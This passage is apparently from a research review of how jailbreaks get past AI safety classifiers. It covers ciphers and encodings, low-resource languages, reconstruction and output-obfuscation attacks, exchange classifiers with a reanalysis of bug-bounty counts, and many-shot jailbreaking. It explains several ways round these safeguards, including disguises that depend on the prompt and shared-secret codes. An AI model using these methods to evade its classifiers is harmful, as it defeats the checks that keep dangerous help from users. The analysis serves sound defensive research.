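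| Form of the request | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 98 | 99 |
| Twelve byte and letter ciphers, each | 0–2 | 0 |
| Words in reverse order | 65 | 73 |
| Look-alike letters | 92 | 75 |
| Invisible characters between letters | 83 | 71 |
| Full-width letters | 85 | 0 |

Both classifiers blocked nearly every harmful request in plain text and almost none in the ciphers, which include Base64 and Morse code. They did much better when the words were still recognisable. The exception is full-width letters, a wide form of the Latin alphabet common in East Asian typesetting, which Llama Guard handled well and the other classifier did not. Llama Guard's success there may partly reflect a tendency to block unusual text, because it also blocked 53 of the 100 harmless requests in that form, up from 23 in plain text.

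The team asked the general-purpose models behind the classifiers to decode each form, to see which ones the classifiers could plausibly read. Llama Guard's base model never decoded 12 of the 19 forms, and WildGuard's never decoded 14. This suggests that the classifiers can't read most of the ciphers.

An inability to decode the text does not explain every failure. Llama Guard's base model could decode seven encoded forms at least occasionally, but Llama Guard blocked more than 2 harmful requests in only five forms, so at least two got through even though the base model could sometimes read them. More training might fix this, but the classifier had to reach a verdict in a single step, while the base model could write out the message piece by piece.

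Zhang and colleagues also looked for requests that a classifier let through even though it had represented the harmful content internally. They trained a probe on plain-text requests and applied it to the encoded ones. In their first analysis, they seemed to find 77 such cases per 100 in one Caesar cipher. But the base model could not decode that cipher at all, so the probe was probably responding to surface features of the text.

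After stricter controls, the clearest cases involved invisible characters, at about 8 per 100 for Llama Guard and 7 per 100 for WildGuard. Further safety training could plausibly fix these cases. The method could not show whether the classifiers had read any of the enciphered text.

The team found little evidence that either classifier blocks text just because it is encoded. Full-width letters are one of the few possible exceptions. Developers who want a classifier to flag encoded text regardless of its content probably have to train it to do so.

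### What repairs reveal about the cause

Classifiers' failures on standard encodings have proved easy to fix. Yang and colleagues added a program that decodes Base64 and Caesar ciphers before the text reaches Llama Guard 3, and fine-tuned the classifier on a tenth of their jailbreak prompts. Detection rose from 2.6% to 98.7% for Base64 and from 4.8% to 84.9% for the Caesar cipher. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a much lighter classifier that caught all 100 harmful Base64 prompts in its test after a program decoded them.

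Fine-tuning on examples alone also helps a lot. Without the decoding program, the fine-tuned Llama Guard caught 92.3% of prompts across ten equally common kinds of attack. Even if every prompt it missed was a Base64 or Caesar prompt, it caught at least 61% of those two kinds combined, up from about 4% before fine-tuning.

However, all the added examples were attacks, and the harmless test prompts were all in plain English. The classifier may have learned to block anything in Base64, and its false-positive rate of 1.1% would not reveal this. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test harmless encoded text or kinds of attack left out of training.

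Other filters also seem to succeed by recognising the form of an attack. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen et al., 2025) tested several filters on an attack that wraps an encrypted request in a programming task. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 5% of the prompts aimed at Llama 3.1 8B, and Llama Guard flagged 56%. Two detectors designed to recognise attacks rather than harmful subjects flagged all of them. Nearly every attack in the study could be detected by at least one filter, but a developer who ran all the filters together would also get the false positives from each.

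Some newer classifiers handle standard encodings much better. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Same Attack, Different Judge* that JEV, a commercial classifier, blocked only about 10% fewer requests in Base64 than in plain text, and no fewer in look-alike letters, though it also flagged 27% of harmless requests.

Classifiers therefore miss standard encodings mainly because their training data has too few examples of them. A small classifier may also be unable to read these encodings, but a short program can decode them first. More training data can only partly solve the problem of new codes. Developers can train a classifier to flag text that is visibly encoded, but if it can't decode the message, it can't tell a weapons question from a cipher puzzle. More examples will help least when the coded message looks like ordinary prose and the classifier can't see the key.

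## Low-resource languages

A low-resource language has little text available for training AI models. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies the term to languages that make up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. Because this measure is based on the amount of text online, Bengali counts as low-resource despite its 285 million native speakers.

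Translating a harmful request into a low-resource language can get it past safety measures, much as encoding it in a cipher can. But developers cannot block the language without shutting out everyone who speaks it.

Safety measures are weaker in low-resource languages partly because the underlying models were trained on so little text in them. Safety examples are even scarcer, since developers write most of them in English. Developers can use a model to write or translate more, but a model that is weak in a language writes it poorly, and a bad translation can make a harmful sentence harmless while it keeps the label "harmful".

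### Translated requests in 2023

Early studies tested the models' own refusal training. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful English requests into low-resource languages and obtained usable help from GPT-4 79% of the time, compared with under 1% in English. Rates were much lower for languages with more resources.

Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate 315 harmful prompts into nine languages. In English, ChatGPT and GPT-4 each gave unsafe answers to fewer than 1% of the prompts. In the three low-resource languages, the average rates were 14.9% for ChatGPT and 10.2% for GPT-4, about three times the rates in the high-resource languages other than English. An attacker who tried all three low-resource languages would have succeeded with GPT-4 on 22.9% of the prompts.

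The team then added a well-known English jailbreak to each translated prompt. Average success rates in other languages rose to 80.9% for ChatGPT and 40.7% for GPT-4, and the choice of language mattered much less than before. The jailbreak worked on 72.1% and 28.3% of the English prompts, so translation added 9 to 12 percentage points.

Some of these answers may have been of little use to the attacker, because *The Language Barrier* (2024) found that models also gave less relevant answers in low-resource languages.

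### Refusals since 2023

Not all newer models follow this pattern. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 model configurations from five model families on the prompts from Deng and colleagues, and 22 failed most often in English. These included all 16 Grok configurations, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. They misunderstood only about 2% of prompts, so incomprehension does not explain the difference. However, many configurations differed only in sampling settings, so the 22 represent far fewer distinct models.

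*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, November 2025) compared six models in ten languages: English, Spanish, German, Chinese, Arabic, Turkish, Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. On 200 plain harmful requests, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 3–8%, depending on the language, and Claude Sonnet 4 to 1.5–6%. Llama 3.1 8B's rate ranged from 6% in English to 54% in its worst language.

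The team also tried two published jailbreaks, one that restates the request in formal logic and one that surrounds it with text meant to prevent a refusal. English was the safest language for plain requests but the least safe for the logic jailbreak, perhaps because models follow complicated instructions best in their strongest languages. This was not true of every model. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no unsafe answers to the surrounding-text jailbreak in English, but 47.5% of its answers were unsafe in another language.

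### A classifier trained only on answers to plain requests

Atil and colleagues also trained small classifiers to judge the answers. They trained them only on answers that one model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave to plain requests. In each classifier, a multilingual language model turns an answer into a list of numbers, and one or two further layers label it safe or unsafe. The table shows the best of 18 versions for each test, which makes the scores somewhat optimistic. Precision is the share of answers labeled unsafe that are actually unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe answers that the classifier detects.

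| Answers tested | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain requests | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| All six models, logic jailbreak | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| All six models, second jailbreak | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Other five models, plain requests | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.68 |

The classifier worked well on jailbreaks that weren't in its training data, probably because a jailbreak changes the prompt far more than the harmful answer. It seems to have done worse on other models' answers to requests without a jailbreak, where nearly half of the answers it flagged were harmless.

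Much of that drop may come from a difference in how many answers were unsafe. About 15% of the other models' plain answers were unsafe, compared with about 64% of the answers to the second jailbreak. With those shares, the precision and recall in the table imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe plain answers and 20% of the safe answers to the jailbreak. These estimates are rough because the team also counted incoherent answers as unsafe, but they don't suggest that the classifier judged plain answers less accurately.

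The languages on which the classifier did best and worst changed from one version to another. Judging from the size of the test sets, the training answers covered all ten languages, so the experiment tested transfer to new attacks and models but not to new languages. Showing the classifier the question along with the answer improved results significantly.

### Translation as augmentation

Developers usually extend a classifier to more languages through augmentation, by translating their labelled English examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes doing this for 46 languages.

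Translated training data has to include harmless examples. An early version of HaloGuard was trained on translations of only the harmful prompts and learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty. The team then translated each harmful prompt together with its harmless counterpart.

A translator that is weak in a language makes errors that are hard to detect. One model refused to translate a prompt and wrote its refusal in Swahili. The English-language filter missed it, and the refusal entered the data as a harmless example. Another provider's Yoruba translations often repeated the same words over and over. For Amharic, a model checked whether harmful prompts had kept their meaning. It rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks, including a manual review, found accurate. The team turned this check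 off for Amharic and similar languages, so the least reliable translations had the weakest quality control.

Small translation errors can also make a label wrong. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026) counts reversed negation, changed numbers, and added or missing violence among the critical errors. *CultureGuard* (2025) describes a filter that translates each example back into English and keeps it only if an English classifier gives it the same label as the original. The filter catches many label changes, but it discards good examples when the translation back into English is bad.

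*CREST* (2025) avoids translating into low-resource languages. It groups 100 languages into clusters, trains on translations into 13 high-resource ones, and relies on the underlying multilingual model to generalize to the others. This can only work for languages that the underlying model already represents reasonably well.

Even accurate translations may not resemble what people write. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *BabelSafe* that translation often loses local expressions and culturally specific meanings, so they generate examples directly in each language. Their 13 language settings include Turkish and Korean but none of the low-resource languages in the studies above, in which models would also be least able to write convincing text.

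A small result in *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial safety classifier, suggests that translated test sets can hide false positives. The classifier flagged 7 of 36 harmless messages originally written in Ukrainian, but none of 12 harmless messages that had been translated. All the messages differed only slightly from harmful ones.

### Misses and false positives by language

HaloGuard's results show why developers need to measure both how often a classifier wrongly blocks harmless prompts and how often it misses harmful ones. The table gives both percentages for HaloGuard's two classifiers, which have 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters.

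| Language group | Blocked in error, small | Missed, small | Blocked in error, large | Missed, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1 | 0.3 | 16.1 | 0.3 |
| European and Semitic | 16.2 | 1.0 | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5 | 1.4 | 17.6 | 1.9 |
| Arabic-script | 22.9 | 2.0 | 17.8 | 2.6 |
| Indic | 68.5 | 5.8 | 60.7 | 9.3 |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7 | 8.7 | 52.6 | 12.0 |

The small classifier would block most harmless users who write in Indic or Southeast Asian languages. Its miss rate alone would not show this problem, because the rate is low in every language group.

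The HaloGuard team blames the low share of harmful examples in those two groups' training data (28.7% and 30.1%). But the share was even lower for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, at 25.4%, and their false positive rate was close to that of English, so the cause is still unclear. The table also has no results for the seven low-resource African languages in the training data.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested several classifiers in eleven languages on hateful statements without slurs and on harmless text that resembles hate speech. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard missed 8.6% of the hateful statements in English, 63.4% in Arabic and 77.1% in Hindi written in Latin letters. It also flagged harmless text less often in Hindi than in English, so false positives alone would suggest that it treated Hindi speakers best. These classifiers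 are meant to judge requests to an AI model, so hate speech is outside their intended task.

Safety checks on AI agents can also depend on the user's language. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 models that decide whether an agent's next action is safe. They translated only the user's request and left the action unchanged. Open models with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block harmless actions more often, by up to 5 percentage points. Only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters missed significantly more attacks, by up to 7.4 points.

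Small differences between languages may be due to chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a classifier had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, a test with 100 cases per language would still show an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst languages.

The scores can also be misleading when another classifier grades the answers. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) further trained a small model on harmless data and used Qwen3Guard to check its answers to harmful prompts. The share of Korean answers that Qwen3Guard flagged rose from 5.2% to 17.9%. Three native speakers confirmed an increase, but one only about 40% to 75% as large.

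### Translating before classifying

A developer could instead translate every message into English and use an English classifier. This avoids building training data for each language and lets a strong translation model make up for a classifier's weakness. It fails if the translation softens a harmful request, and it creates a false positive if the translation makes a harmless phrase sound threatening. The capability gap also remains if the guarded model handles the language better than the translator does.

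Translation also adds delay and computation to every message. It is especially hard to use with output classifiers that check an answer as it is generated, because the meaning of an unfinished sentence may depend on words that come later.

Researchers disagree about how much translation errors matter. Deng and colleagues graded machine-translated answers and found that judging safety did not require a high-quality translation. Atil and colleagues found in preliminary tests that GPT-4o graded answers more accurately in the original language. Both could be right, since GPT-4o is a newer model and may lose more from a poor translation than it gains from reading English. Neither team tested translating the input to a small classifier, where translation would probably help most.

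### Training gap or capability gap

Studies of refusals suggest that much of the problem is a training gap. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) found that three models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in low-resource ones. The pattern of internal activity that separates harmful from harmless requests in high-resource languages also did so in low-resource ones, but harmful requests scored lower on it, so fewer reached the threshold at which the model refuses. The researchers improved the separation without retraining the models, in some cases by resetting the threshold with a few examples in the target language.

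*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for four African languages. But *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) reports that when harmless prompts closely resemble harmful ones, the internal separation between them weakens as language resources decrease. Models may therefore distinguish a weapons request in a low-resource language from an unrelated harmless prompt but still confuse it with a legitimate chemistry question.

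These studies concern what the guarded model understands, but a smaller classifier may understand less. Sabadin and colleagues measured how well classifiers ranked hateful statements above harmless lookalikes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The smallest Qwen3Guard averaged 0.65 in nine languages and the 8-billion-parameter version averaged 0.81, which suggests a capability gap that a larger model can narrow. The larger version still scored below 0.6 in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters.

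PolyGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier, also scored below 0.6 in both, although its developers had trained it on Arabic and Hindi. *PolyGuard* (2025) describes building that data by machine translation. The Hindi examples may have been in the wrong script, which would be a training gap. HaloGuard's developers, for instance, told their translators never to write Hindi in Latin letters.

None of these studies trained small and large classifiers on the same well-written examples in a low-resource language, so their results don't show how much each cause contributes. Most likely, training gaps explain most misses on plain translated requests, while capability gaps matter more when the classifier has to tell similar requests apart.

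Stronger multilingual models have probably narrowed the problem for plain requests, since the rates for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 varied little between languages. There is less evidence about the strongest classifiers. In Demirkiran and Ernstberger's tests, the error rates of the leading commercial models changed by at most about one point across languages. But only one of those models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was tested on Swahili and Amharic, and it gave the same verdicts even when the team removed the user's request. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model, also stayed within about one point in all five languages.

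## Disguised answers and requests reassembled inside one conversation

Ciphers and low-resource languages make text hard to classify. Attackers can also use plain English and make the harm depend on how parts of a conversation combine. Anthropic's first classifiers were vulnerable to this because one checked only the prompt and the other only the answer.

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported two classes of attack that had got past those classifiers in further testing. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters a harmful request through a longer, innocent-looking prompt and has the guarded model reassemble it. In output obfuscation, the attacker has the model disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that nobody could interpret it without the prompt.

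### Why two separate classifiers miss these attacks

The first system relied on its input classifier to block attempts to set up a code. If the input classifier missed one, the output classifier received an answer it could not interpret.

A simplified case shows why training both classifiers better may not help. Suppose there are two possible prompts and two possible answers, all four combinations are equally common, and the prompt determines what the answer means.

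| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | harmful | harmless |
| Prompt 2 | harmless | harmful |

Half of the exchanges that begin with each prompt are harmful, so the best possible input classifier gives both prompts a score of 50%. The best possible output classifier gives both answers 50% for the same reason. All four exchanges get the same pair of scores, so no way of combining the scores can separate the harmful exchanges from the harmless ones. The system will get half of the exchanges wrong on average, whereas a classifier that reads the prompt and answer together could get all of them right.

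Real conversations are less clear-cut than the table. A prompt that sets up a disguise often looks odd, and a disguised answer often keeps some trace of its subject, so separate classifiers still catch many of these attacks. But attackers can try to remove these signs, and the more they succeed, the closer the conversation comes to the case in the table.

A reconstruction attack on its own is a different problem, because the prompt contains the whole request, and a careful expert could probably find it there. The input classifier therefore has the evidence it needs, but it has to find and assemble the pieces in a single step, while the guarded model can write them out one at a time. This looks more like a capability gap, possibly combined with a training gap. The view limit appears when the attacker also disguises the answer in a way that depends on the prompt.

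### Disguises that can be read without the prompt

Many disguises, such as standard encodings, don't create a view limit because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, they can be understood from the answer alone. If an output classifier misses one of these, the developer can add training examples, decode the text first, or train a larger classifier. These remedies don't help if the meaning depends on a private convention in the prompt, which the output classifier doesn't see.

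A developer could sort missed attacks by giving each answer to the strongest available model, first alone and then with its prompt. If the model detects the harm from the answer alone, the output classifier should in principle be able to detect it too. If the model detects the harm only when given the prompt as well, the output classifier is limited by not seeing the prompt. Some cases will fall in between, because an expert may be able to guess an answer's real subject from its structure without being certain.

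Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many of the first system's failures came from a view limit and how many a better output classifier could have prevented.

### Judging the answer together with its prompt

Their remedy was an exchange classifier. It first reads the prompt alone, as an input classifier would, and can block the request before the model answers. As the model writes, the classifier reads each new batch of tokens in the context of the prompt and the answer so far. The system saves and reuses its computations on the earlier text, so it does not have to reprocess the whole conversation for every batch.

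Reading the response together with the prompt should help with both classes of attack. A disguised answer is easier to interpret next to the prompt that explains the disguise. Reconstruction attacks often became detectable once the model began to answer, because it tended to reassemble the request in a form resembling the ciphers that input classifiers learn to block.

The team's standard input classifiers worked well as exchange classifiers, so it used one unchanged, with no special training data. This is encouraging for developers who already have an input classifier, though one that has never seen disguised answers paired with their prompts might still improve with such examples.

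Independent evidence also supports a wider view. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, collected 41,944 prompts and answers from seven open models. Just over half of the prompts were labelled "malicious", but a judging model rated only 3.7% of the answers harmful, mostly because the models responded safely. The two labels also mean different things, since many "malicious" prompts were attempts to override a model's instructions, not requests for dangerous information.

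The team trained five classifiers on prompts with their answers, then tested them with and without the answers. It scored them by AUPRC, which summarises a classifier's precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing would score about 0.04 here. Four of the classifiers scored between 0.38 and 0.51 on the prompt alone and between 0.65 and 0.71 with the answer. The fifth, Llama Guard 3, scored 0.05 without the answer and 0.89 with it.

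These gains probably overstate the value of the answer, because Mishra and colleagues did not train any classifiers on prompts alone for comparison. They also did not test classifiers that see only the answer, the comparison that matters most for output obfuscation. Atil and colleagues came closer to that comparison in their multilingual study and found that adding the question to the answer helped. Neither group set out to test answers whose meaning depends on a convention in the prompt.

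Mishra and colleagues also found that classifiers can assess an answer before it is complete. With only the first 30% of an answer, their classifiers reached about 85–95% of the AUPRC they achieved with the full text. This result may not hold for disguised answers, because the opening words of an ordinary answer often reveal whether the model is refusing or complying, and a disguise may hide that signal.

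### Thirteen vulnerabilities against two

Cunningham and colleagues compared the old and new designs by offering rewards to people who could break them. The participants looked for strategies for getting detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it got at least half the detail of an unguarded answer on more than five of the eight questions.

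The table gives the results and adds intervals calculated from the published counts, using the limits in *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable*, a statistical reference table.

| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries from attackers | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Rate per million queries | 18.7 | 8.8 |
| 95% interval for that rate | 10–32 | 1–32 |
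| Attacks that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Rate per million queries | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| 95% interval for that rate | 2–15 | 0.1–25 |

The separate classifiers had 2.1 times the exchange classifier's rate of high-risk vulnerabilities. The paper reports a 2.2-fold improvement, slightly more than its counts imply. Anthropic says in its public summary that the exchange classifier "cut successful jailbreaking attempts by more than half". The observed rates did fall by that much, but the counts are too small to establish that the design itself produces a reduction that large.

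The intervals come from treating the discovery of vulnerabilities as a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a constant average rate. A count of 2 could easily arise when the expected number is anywhere from 0.24 to 7.22. At 0.24, there would be only a 2.5% chance of finding 2 or more, and at 7.22, only a 2.5% chance of finding 2 or fewer. Dividing both limits by 0.226 million queries gives the interval for the rate:

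$$\frac{0.24}{0.226} \approx 1 \qquad \frac{7.22}{0.226} \approx 32$$

The same calculation for 13 vulnerabilities in 0.695 million queries gives 10 to 32. The interval for the exchange classifier contains the entire interval for the separate classifiers.

Overlapping intervals do not settle the matter, because two rates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. A direct comparison starts from the assumption that both designs are equally vulnerable. The 15 vulnerabilities should then be divided roughly in proportion to the number of queries. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of the queries, so it should have had about 3.7 of the vulnerabilities. The probability that it would have 2 or fewer by luck is

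$$P(X \le 2) = \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{15}{k}\, 0.245^{k}\, 0.755^{15-k} \approx 0.25$$

A result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would therefore occur about one time in four even if the new design were no better. This probability comes from an exact test for comparing two small counts, of the kind Fay (2026) implements for a statistical software package in *exactci*. The matching 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates is about 0.5 to 19, so the data are consistent with the exchange classifier being anywhere from twice as vulnerable as the old design to 19 times less vulnerable.

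The counts provide almost no evidence that the exchange classifier was an improvement against attacks that answered all eight questions. If the designs were equally vulnerable, the expected number of these attacks against the exchange classifier would be 1.2, and the probability of finding 1 or none would be 64%. Participants found 1.

If the true difference is about twofold, a standard approximation suggests that a test would need around 2.3 million queries against each system to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. That is about ten times as many as the exchange classifier received.

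Two later systems from the same team also judge answers together with their prompts, and including them strengthens the case somewhat. Participants found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries against the first and 1 in 198,000 queries against the second, the production system. Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. A difference at least this favourable would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time. But the later systems had other improvements too, so the combined figure is less informative about exchange classification itself.

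### What else differed between the two tests

The exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4, while the separate classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the difference in models mattered much, because earlier tests had shown that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. Those tests do not show whether a more capable model follows complicated instructions about disguises better. If it does, the exchange classifier's task would have been harder.

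A more serious problem is that the team changed two things at once. The old system used a small internal model to judge the answers, while the new one used a classifier built from the larger Claude 3.5 Haiku and also showed it the prompts. Larger classifiers generally catch more attacks, so some or all of the improvement could have come from size. To isolate the effect of seeing the prompts, the team would have had to train a classifier of the same size on answers alone.

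The exchange classifier achieved this improvement without blocking more harmless traffic. The team set the thresholds so that each system would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat. In the first week after deployment, the separate classifiers refused 0.073% of real traffic and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%. The exchange classifier used a larger model, so it took about 50% more compute to run.

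The separate classifiers also faced three times as many queries. The rate per query adjusts for this, but it assumes that vulnerabilities turn up at a constant rate. Attackers learn as they go, and someone who finds one weakness may quickly find several variations on it, so a longer campaign could produce more vulnerabilities per query. Such clusters also make the Poisson intervals too narrow.

Even the number of queries depends partly on the classifier. The team counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using the programme for other purposes. Two systems that refuse different queries can therefore produce different totals from the same people. The paper does not report how much this affected the comparison.

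Participants reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four attacks that got every question answered under the old system, and 100 hours on the only such attack under the new one. This is weak evidence that the new design is harder to break, because it relies on one attack against that design and on the participants' own time estimates. In the next exchange-based system, finding a high-risk vulnerability took an average of 33 hours, but the team had by then given participants sample questions and grading rubrics, which may have made them faster.

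Exchange classifiers are probably an improvement. The main evidence is that they remove a known blind spot and that other studies found more context helps. The contest results also support this, but they leave the size of the improvement almost unknown.

### What a disguise costs the attacker

A model that has to reassemble a request and disguise its answer has less capacity left for the question. Cunningham and colleagues measured this loss on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly under normal conditions, and 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the answer.

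Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Opus 4 normally scored 49 points above that. The first attack reduced this lead to 7 points, a loss of about 85%, and the second reduced it to 24, a loss of about half.

These losses offer some protection. If an attacker gets past the classifier but the model is badly impaired, the attacker may receive wrong instructions and be unable to tell. Impaired answers are also less likely to contain half the detail of an unguarded answer, so the loss of capability probably reduced the number of high-risk vulnerabilities in the contest.

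The difference between the two attacks worries Cunningham and colleagues. If every disguise removed most of the model's ability, developers could count on that loss as an extra safeguard. Because the loss varies so much, the team expects that attackers can develop new attacks that preserve more of the model's ability and still get past the classifiers. Two attacks are a small sample, but with 198 questions the gap of nearly 17 points between them is too large to be explained by chance.

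Neither attack used a disguise that depended on the prompt, which is the kind that creates a view limit. The results therefore don't show how much capability a model loses when it uses such a disguise.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a broader study from Anthropic, suggests that the loss of capability from jailbreaking is shrinking. The team applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models on five biology and science tests. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers, and most of the 28 came from people who had attacked deployed safeguards. The team scored each jailbreak by its best result across ten ways of asking the questions, assuming that a determined attacker would look for the most effective one.

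On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost about 33% of its normal score under the jailbreaks, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost about 8% when it reasoned at maximum length. Even under the jailbreaks, Opus 4.6 averaged higher on every test than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Much of the improvement came from decoding, since stronger models could read ciphers that weaker ones couldn't. Anthropic has since released more capable models, so the loss may now be even smaller.

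Losses were larger on tasks that require reasoning. Averaged over all the models, the jailbreaks reduced scores by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and by 12% on a biology test that mainly requires recall. The average loss was 40% in a preliminary test of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training, which worked as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps. Zhu and colleagues treat the link with reasoning as suggestive because there were only five tests, which also differed in other ways.

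Multiple-choice tests may also understate how much disguising an answer degrades it. The final answer on these tests is a single letter, while someone seeking help with a weapon would need long, accurate instructions written entirely in disguise. Errors that rarely change the letter could still make those instructions fail. The study used harmless questions, and the team assumed that answers to harmful ones would degrade by a similar amount.

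Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not rely on the loss of capability that a jailbreak causes when they argue that a model is safe to release. This seems right for the strongest models, because the loss shrinks as models improve and so offers the least protection where the danger is greatest. The loss is still worth measuring for a particular model and kind of attack, because it helps distinguish a serious vulnerability from one that produces only confused answers.

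### What an exchange classifier still cannot see

A classifier that sees the prompt may still fail to interpret a disguised answer. It has to find the relevant convention in the prompt, retain it, and apply it to every batch of text. A small classifier may fail at this even when the guarded model succeeds. Replacing an output classifier with an exchange classifier can therefore supply the missing context and still leave a classifier that is too weak to use it.

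Zhu and colleagues tested their 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's deployed exchange classifier for biology, using 25 harmful requests. It blocked most of the jailbreaks nearly every time. Some complicated ciphers got past it in 52–92% of cases but reduced the model's performance by about a third. One automated attack got past it in 92–100% of cases and reduced performance by less than 5%. The classifier received the full exchange each time, so missing context did not cause these failures.

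Because an exchange classifier reads the prompt as well as the answer, an attacker can try to mislead it through the prompt. An output classifier doesn't read the prompt, which is a reason to keep one alongside the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues mention this combination as a possible extra layer of defence, but they tested the exchange classifier alone because it was simpler.

A classifier limited to one conversation cannot detect whether the same person has split a dangerous task across several, or verify who the user is. In a 2026 description of the cybersecurity safeguards for its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic explains that much of the daily work of security professionals, such as testing whether a network can be broken into, looks the same as an attack. The difference is who is doing the work and whether they have permission.

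A user can claim to have permission, but an attacker can make the same claim, so the text of the exchange can't establish who has it. Verifying users would add the missing information. Anthropic responded by having Fable 5's classifiers block this kind of work for everyone until it has better ways to restrict access to people it can identify. This reduces the risk of missed attacks but also blocks legitimate users.

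The guarded model and the user could also share a secret that never appears in their conversation. Ball and colleagues prove that a model built to cooperate with an attacker can use a shared secret key to defeat any prompt filter that runs in a practical amount of time. Like most of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It covers only prompts, but a model that hid its answers with the same key would presumably defeat an exchange classifier too.

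An ordinary user has no obvious way to establish such a secret with a commercial model. The main exception is a fine-tuning service, where a customer can teach the model a code before the conversation starts, as in the cipher experiments by Youstra and colleagues. A developer offering this service would need to inspect the customer's training data as well as later exchanges.

Finally, a classifier can only classify the text that other software delivers to it. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that bugs in this software can act as effective jailbreaks, however good the classifier is. Developers therefore need to test the whole system and check that the classifier receives the same conversation as the guarded model.

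## Many-shot prompts and very long contexts

A classifier that reads the prompt must handle prompts as long as the guarded model accepts, which can be several books' worth of text. Many-shot jailbreaking exploits this length and doesn't require encoding or disguising the text. The attacker fills the prompt with an invented dialogue in which an assistant answers harmful questions, sometimes hundreds of them, and puts the real question at the end.

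### How examples change a model's behaviour

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning. If a user shows a model a few dozen product reviews sorted in an unusual way, the model will usually sort the next one the same way. This happens because developers first train these models to predict how a text continues, and a text that has followed a pattern a hundred times will probably follow it again. A many-shot prompt uses this tendency by giving the model many examples of an assistant that never refuses a request.

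Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, tested this on models of the time, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2.0. On Claude 2.0, the attack never worked with 5 examples but worked consistently with 256. The effect followed a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ examples})\big] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

The left side measures the model's resistance as the negative log probability that it gives a particular harmful answer after $n$ examples, averaged over many questions. Lower values mean a more effective attack. $C$ sets the initial resistance, the exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly resistance falls as the attacker adds examples, and $K$ is the level it never falls below. If $K$ is zero, the curve is a straight line on log-log axes, with a height that depends on $C$ and a slope of $-\alpha$.

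Tasks unrelated to harm, such as trivia and logic questions, followed similar curves. This suggests that many-shot jailbreaking works through ordinary in-context learning, so suppressing the jailbreak inside the model may also damage an ability that users rely on. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents, meaning they learned faster from the examples.

### What refusal training did and did not change

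Refusal training raised $C$ but left $\alpha$ almost unchanged. The models became less likely to answer a harmful question when the prompt contained no examples, but adding examples still weakened their resistance at about the same rate.

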